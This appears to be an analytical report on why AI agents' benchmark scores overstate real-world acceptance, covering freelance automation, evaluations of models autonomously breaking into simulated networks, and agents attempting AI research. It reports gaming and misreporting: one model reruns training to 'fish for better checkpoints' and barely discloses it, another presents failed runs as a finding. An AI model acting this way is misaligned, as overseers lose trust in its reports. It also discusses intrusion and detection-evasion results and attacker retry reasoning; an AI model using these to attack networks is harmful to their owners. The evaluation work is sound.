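Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when measured by test results and 8 minutes when measured by maintainers' judgments. That ratio implies a delay of just under ten months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about a year and a half if they double every seven months. For visual computer use, a ratio between 40 and 100 implies a delay of 19 to 24 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

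METR comes closest to this position. It found similar exponential trends in different fields, and it thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the faults that maintainers found. But it doesn't estimate a delay, and it found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly. If that evidence is correct, the delay grows. For example, if the messy horizon doubled every 5 months instead of every 3.6, the delay would grow by 1.4 months with each doubling.

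Elicitation alone probably can't close the gap. METR tried Claude Code and Codex on its own tasks and found no significant difference from its usual scaffolds, although it scored the results with a program and did not measure acceptance. On the Remote Labor Index, the change in set-up seems to account for less than half of the rise up to July.

The third position is that acceptance rates rise quickly once they are no longer near zero. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in July that the best score had more than quadrupled in under eight months, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also called the rise significant. The November result strengthens their case, because the automation rate rose far more between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 than the AA-Briefcase rubric score did.

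The threshold model predicts this kind of jump, but also that later jumps will be smaller. Acceptance rises fastest when average quality is close to the bar, where the best agent is now. Raising acceptance from 90% to 99% would take about as much improvement in quality as raising it from 16% to 52%. The third position is therefore a good guide to work where a client can tolerate frequent failures, and the first is more relevant where nearly every deliverable has to be right.

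### How forecasters adjust

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, has moved away from benchmarks. Its earlier model relied on time horizons to predict an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such dates depended heavily on guesswork. According to METR's January note, one parameter, which describes how the growth of time horizons will speed up, could put the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

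By November the project was relying mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to predict when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human ones. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

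This approach avoids having to correct a benchmark score, because a real speed-up already includes the time people spend checking and repairing bad output. But people estimate their own speed-up badly. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic. Their model also gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believe has happened. AI companies also have expert users and a lot of work that programs can check, so a speed-up there is weak evidence of when an agent could redesign a bathroom.

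Epoch AI tests whether agents can do its own staff's jobs. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent that meets 65% of the criteria isn't necessarily 65% of the way to automation, because the unmet criteria may be the hardest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone using the report would have had to find the mistake and repeat the experiment.

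Hong and colleagues expect automation to come task by task, as AI's work on each one meets the required standard. This has started at Epoch, which now partly automates the basic charts that it had dropped from the test. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to automate his own job in an earlier test. The AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

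### From an automation rate to jobs

The Center for AI Safety says the trend in its scores "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. The trend shows the direction, but an automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that agents could take over 41.3% of remote jobs.

Jobs usually include some of the physical work, teamwork and client contact that the benchmark leaves out. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to a limited form of general intelligence, but notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. An architect, for example, draws plans but also visits the site, talks clients out of bad ideas and deals with the builder. If an agent draws the plans, the architect may take on more clients, or the firm may need fewer architects.

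Somebody also has to check the work, because the client doesn't know in advance which deliverables are acceptable. Suppose a professional redoes every rejected job from scratch. With one hour of review and an automation rate of 41.3%, human time on the median project falls from 11.5 hours to 7.8, a saving of about 33%. With three hours of review, the saving is only 15%. Repairing rejected work instead of starting again would save more. According to METR's January note, the effort per failure may grow as agents improve, because their remaining failures tend to be more complex.

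How failures are spread across projects matters as much as how many there are. An agent could reach 41.3% by succeeding on about two fifths of every kind of project. Clients would then have to check everything, and the agent would help many freelancers work faster. It could also reach 41.3% by succeeding on nearly all the audio work and almost none of the architecture. Clients could then hand over audio with little checking, which could put most audio freelancers out of work. METR found a pattern between these two for GPT-5 on software tasks near its time horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

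Liability can keep people in a job that an agent could do. When Deloitte's report turned out to contain invented references, the Australian government could ask the firm for its money back. A client who runs an agent directly bears the loss from its mistakes unless the agent's developer agrees to cover it. That risk hardly matters for a poster, but for a building plan the client may want a qualified person to take responsibility, and that person has to spend time checking the plan.

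Price can also hold automation back. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Clients may therefore use a cheaper agent with a lower acceptance rate, even if the most capable agent sets a benchmark record.

Low prices can also increase demand. Suppose clients order 1,000 logos a month from designers at $200 each. An agent then becomes available that charges $5 per attempt and succeeds 41.3% of the time, and clients order 3,000 logos a month from it. When the agent fails, the original clients go back to a designer, but the new clients give up because they wouldn't pay $200. Ignoring the cost of review, the agent makes 1,239 of the 1,826 finished logos, or 68%, and receives 11% of the money clients spend. Designers lose 41% of their orders.

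## What acceptance rates imply for dangerous autonomous capability

In November 2026, evaluators judged that clients would accept GPT-6 Astra's work on about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed.

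This contrast arises partly because many of the freelance projects need sound, drawing or 3D modelling, which a break-in doesn't. But much harmful work also has no client who can reject it, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence that an agent can't do harm.

### Harm without a client

Somebody who uses an agent to break into a network doesn't need it to do the job well. They can tell whether it got in without two hours of expert review, and code that a maintainer would refuse to merge is good enough if it works once. Partial success can also do damage. An intruder who never gains full control of the network might still copy the customer records, whereas a client can't use half an advertisement.

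Failed attempts may also matter very little. An agent with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A client could also run the agent 20 times, but would have to find any good deliverables among the bad ones. At GDPval's average review time of 109 minutes, reviewing all 20 would take about 36 hours.

Attempts on the same target often aren't independent. Suppose the 5% success rate is an average over many companies, and the agent has a 50% chance against one company in ten and no chance against the rest. Twenty attempts on one randomly chosen company then succeed only about 10% of the time, but one attempt on each of 20 companies has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An intruder who doesn't care which company suffers can therefore improve the odds by spreading attempts across companies, but the bakery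 can't use this approach because it needs its own advertisement.

Retrying helps an attacker less when failures have consequences. If one failed attempt in five alerts the company and ends the attack, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64% to 21%. A failure can also use up scarce materials, leave evidence for the police or prompt the victim to fix the weakness.

### The AI Security Institute's network test

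AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new test aims to show whether models can find and exploit a way in when nobody has planted one. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table gives the results reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

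| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%, and an intruder in the same position would rarely need to retry.

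The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team to watch it and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

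The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task harder or easier, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. But a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can download. On The Last Ones, an older and easier AISI network, AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

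### How little warning a low success rate gives

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A client who got usable work three times in ten might well look for another supplier, but an intruder with an independent 30% chance per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

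The success rate also rose quickly. AISI later found that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also solved a second network that no model had solved before.

Using more compute on each attempt also improves results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of compute added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. An evaluator who stops runs early will therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with longer runs. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

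Failing every attempt can be uninformative if there are few attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all of 12 independent attempts 54% of the time. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run, 59 runs would cost about $25,000.

The security company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten long attack scenarios, and at least once in nine of the ten. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can try again.

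Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of its successes, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One such flaw can affect everyone who uses the program, even if the model's overall success rate would be poor for a contractor.

The two evaluations partly disagree about well-protected targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. AISI considers its result evidence that both Astra models can carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The extra starting access and the lack of defenders may explain some of this difference. "Hardened" also covers a wide range, from a company network that follows good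 practice to a product that specialists have spent years securing.

### Harm that has to last or go unnoticed

Some harmful work is much more like client work, because one defect can end it. Suppose an agent is trying to stay hidden in a network, and each day it has a 2% chance of making a mistake that the defenders notice. The operation has a 55% chance of lasting 30 days (0.98^30) but only a 0.06% chance of lasting a year. This is the all-pass formula, with each day counted as a blocker. Retrying doesn't help much, since ten such year-long operations would have about a 0.6% chance that even one survived.

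AISI doesn't make this argument, but its caveats are consistent with it. The simulation had no security team, so the test couldn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

Irregular has more direct evidence. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success on the long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but success on separate evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. Evidently, a model can improve at attacks without improving much at hiding them. But the evasion result comes from only part of a set of 22 short tasks, so it is weak evidence about operations that last for months.

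The argument is also little reassurance about harm that takes only hours. An agent that needs 5 hours 18 minutes could finish before the morning shift arrives. AISI also describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows what a model can do on that test but not its upper limit.

### AI research, where researchers are the clients

Acceptance matters most for the automation of AI research. Many people, including some at the leading AI companies, consider self-improving AI extremely dangerous, partly because it could advance faster than people can check it. The clients in this case are AI researchers, and an agent speeds them up much less if they have to reject or redo its work.

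Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to a test with real clients. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

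Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days. It had $3,000 to cover its own model usage and separate credit for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get reviews from AI tools. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both.

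| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-table paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

With partial credit on the first four rows, the papers would have scored 50% and 44%. These scores overstate their quality, because the lowest mark is 1, so even the worst possible paper would get 25%.

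The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, rejected them all and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method would work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

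More attempts didn't help, because they weren't independent. The agents revised their papers repeatedly, but their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so each draft kept the same basic flaw. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

A rejection from NeurIPS is fairly weak evidence on its own. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same submissions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. But these two papers got very low overall scores from reviewers who had spent months on the same questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own methods. However, both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

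Two papers are a very small sample, and no human team tried to answer the same questions in six days. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers also repeated the data-table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The model used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways.

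### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the published method and had no internet access.

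On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for slower training and excluded gains outside the rules, and even that 15% seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but Fable 5 may have been a poor choice for this test, because Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

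Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and choosing the best. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If a method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 1.9 points above the method's true average. A researcher who reports the best of 20 noisy results may therefore have found no real improvement, whereas an intruder who gets in on the twentieth attempt has still succeeded.

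Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all, so Epoch's staff had to check everything. These checks add to the review time in the break-even calculation. A company that skipped them might build its next model on a useless method.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, even when they used Sol, which reported a negative result. This may be because their agents had to satisfy reviewers, while Epoch's had to raise a score. But the set-ups also differed in other ways, and there were too few runs to confirm this explanation.

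Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial copy, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Carrying out the method was therefore difficult even for models that probably knew the idea. But Epoch used only one human method as its target, and neither study covers Fable 5.2, whose automation rate on freelance projects is more than twice that of Fable 5.1.

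### What rejected research does and doesn't rule out

These results are good evidence that the models tested couldn't take over whole research projects. They are weaker evidence that AI won't speed up research, because agents that do the engineering can save researchers a lot of time even if they don't produce good research ideas. Kirgis and colleagues accept that rapid progress might not require the open-ended skills they tested.

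Much of AI research also consists of improving a measured score, such as the speed of a training run. An agent can try thousands of changes, and a program can discard the failures. If somebody repeats the best run to rule out luck, this work is more like a break-in, where a program can check success, than a bathroom design, which a client has to judge.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis results, points out that even if agents overcame these weaknesses, other bottlenecks could slow progress, such as limited computing power and experiments that need real-world data. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that more data will resolve the matter, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and may still disagree as much as before after seeing the same evidence.

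### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities call for stronger precautions. OpenAI puts a model in its top category for cyberattack capability, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts could arguably meet it.

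Thresholds for research automation compare the model with employees. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. The sign would be either an agent better than human research scientists or several months in which advances as large as a new generation of models take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

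These definitions depend on acceptance, because an agent replaces an entry-level researcher only if colleagues can use what it produces. A benchmark can show that a model falls far short, but once models get nearly everything right, it can no longer distinguish one that is almost good enough from one well past the threshold. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, refers to this difficulty, describing research-related capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

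### Asking the staff

Developers have partly filled this gap by surveying their own employees. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, published in November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding agent. They were asked how much the model raised their productivity and whether it had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. The median estimate was a 100% gain and the mean was 220%, so a few people gave very high figures. None thought the model had reached the threshold.

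Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 employees at random, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 15% of all staff disagreeing. Heavy users know the model's weaknesses well, but they may be unusually enthusiastic or have work that suits it. Employees also have a financial interest in their company's models, and a "yes" could lead to costly precautions or delay a release. The productivity estimates are probably the least reliable part, since developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

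The question about the threshold also requires each person to imagine a whole job. A better survey would ask staff about the last ten tasks they gave an agent and whether they used each result as it was, repaired it or threw it away. The answers would give an actual acceptance rate from people who needed the work.

Besides its researchers' opinions, OpenAI now publishes data on how much staff use agents, how researchers divide their time, how many lines of code change and how many experiments the company runs (*Research acceleration*, 2026). These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but some measure activity more than useful results. The agents in the Kirgis study, for example, ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers.

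### What evaluators should report

The right success rate depends on what would make the harm happen.

| Kind of risk | Main figure | Conditions to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough and failures are cheap | Chance of at least one success within a stated budget | Number of attempts, cost of each, and whether failures fall on the same targets |
| The agent must operate for a long time or unnoticed | Share of runs that finish without a fatal mistake or detection | Length of the operation and whether defenders were active |
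| The agent replaces researchers | Share of its results that expert researchers accept | Human baseline, review time and number of rejected drafts |

For the first kind, an average over attempts can hide the danger. Irregular's 59% average would have hidden it without the accompanying figure of nine scenarios out of ten. When evaluators record no successes, they should also say how high the true success rate could be. For the second, they need defenders who can respond, because an agent that sets off every alarm will look perfect in a simulation where nobody responds.

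Assessing an agent's ability to do research requires counting its rejected drafts, because a company can try many times. Suppose an agent writes 200 papers at $3,000 each and one is good enough to publish. Its acceptance rate is 0.5%, and the good paper costs $600,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But if a researcher needs a day to review each paper, reviewing them all also takes 200 working days.
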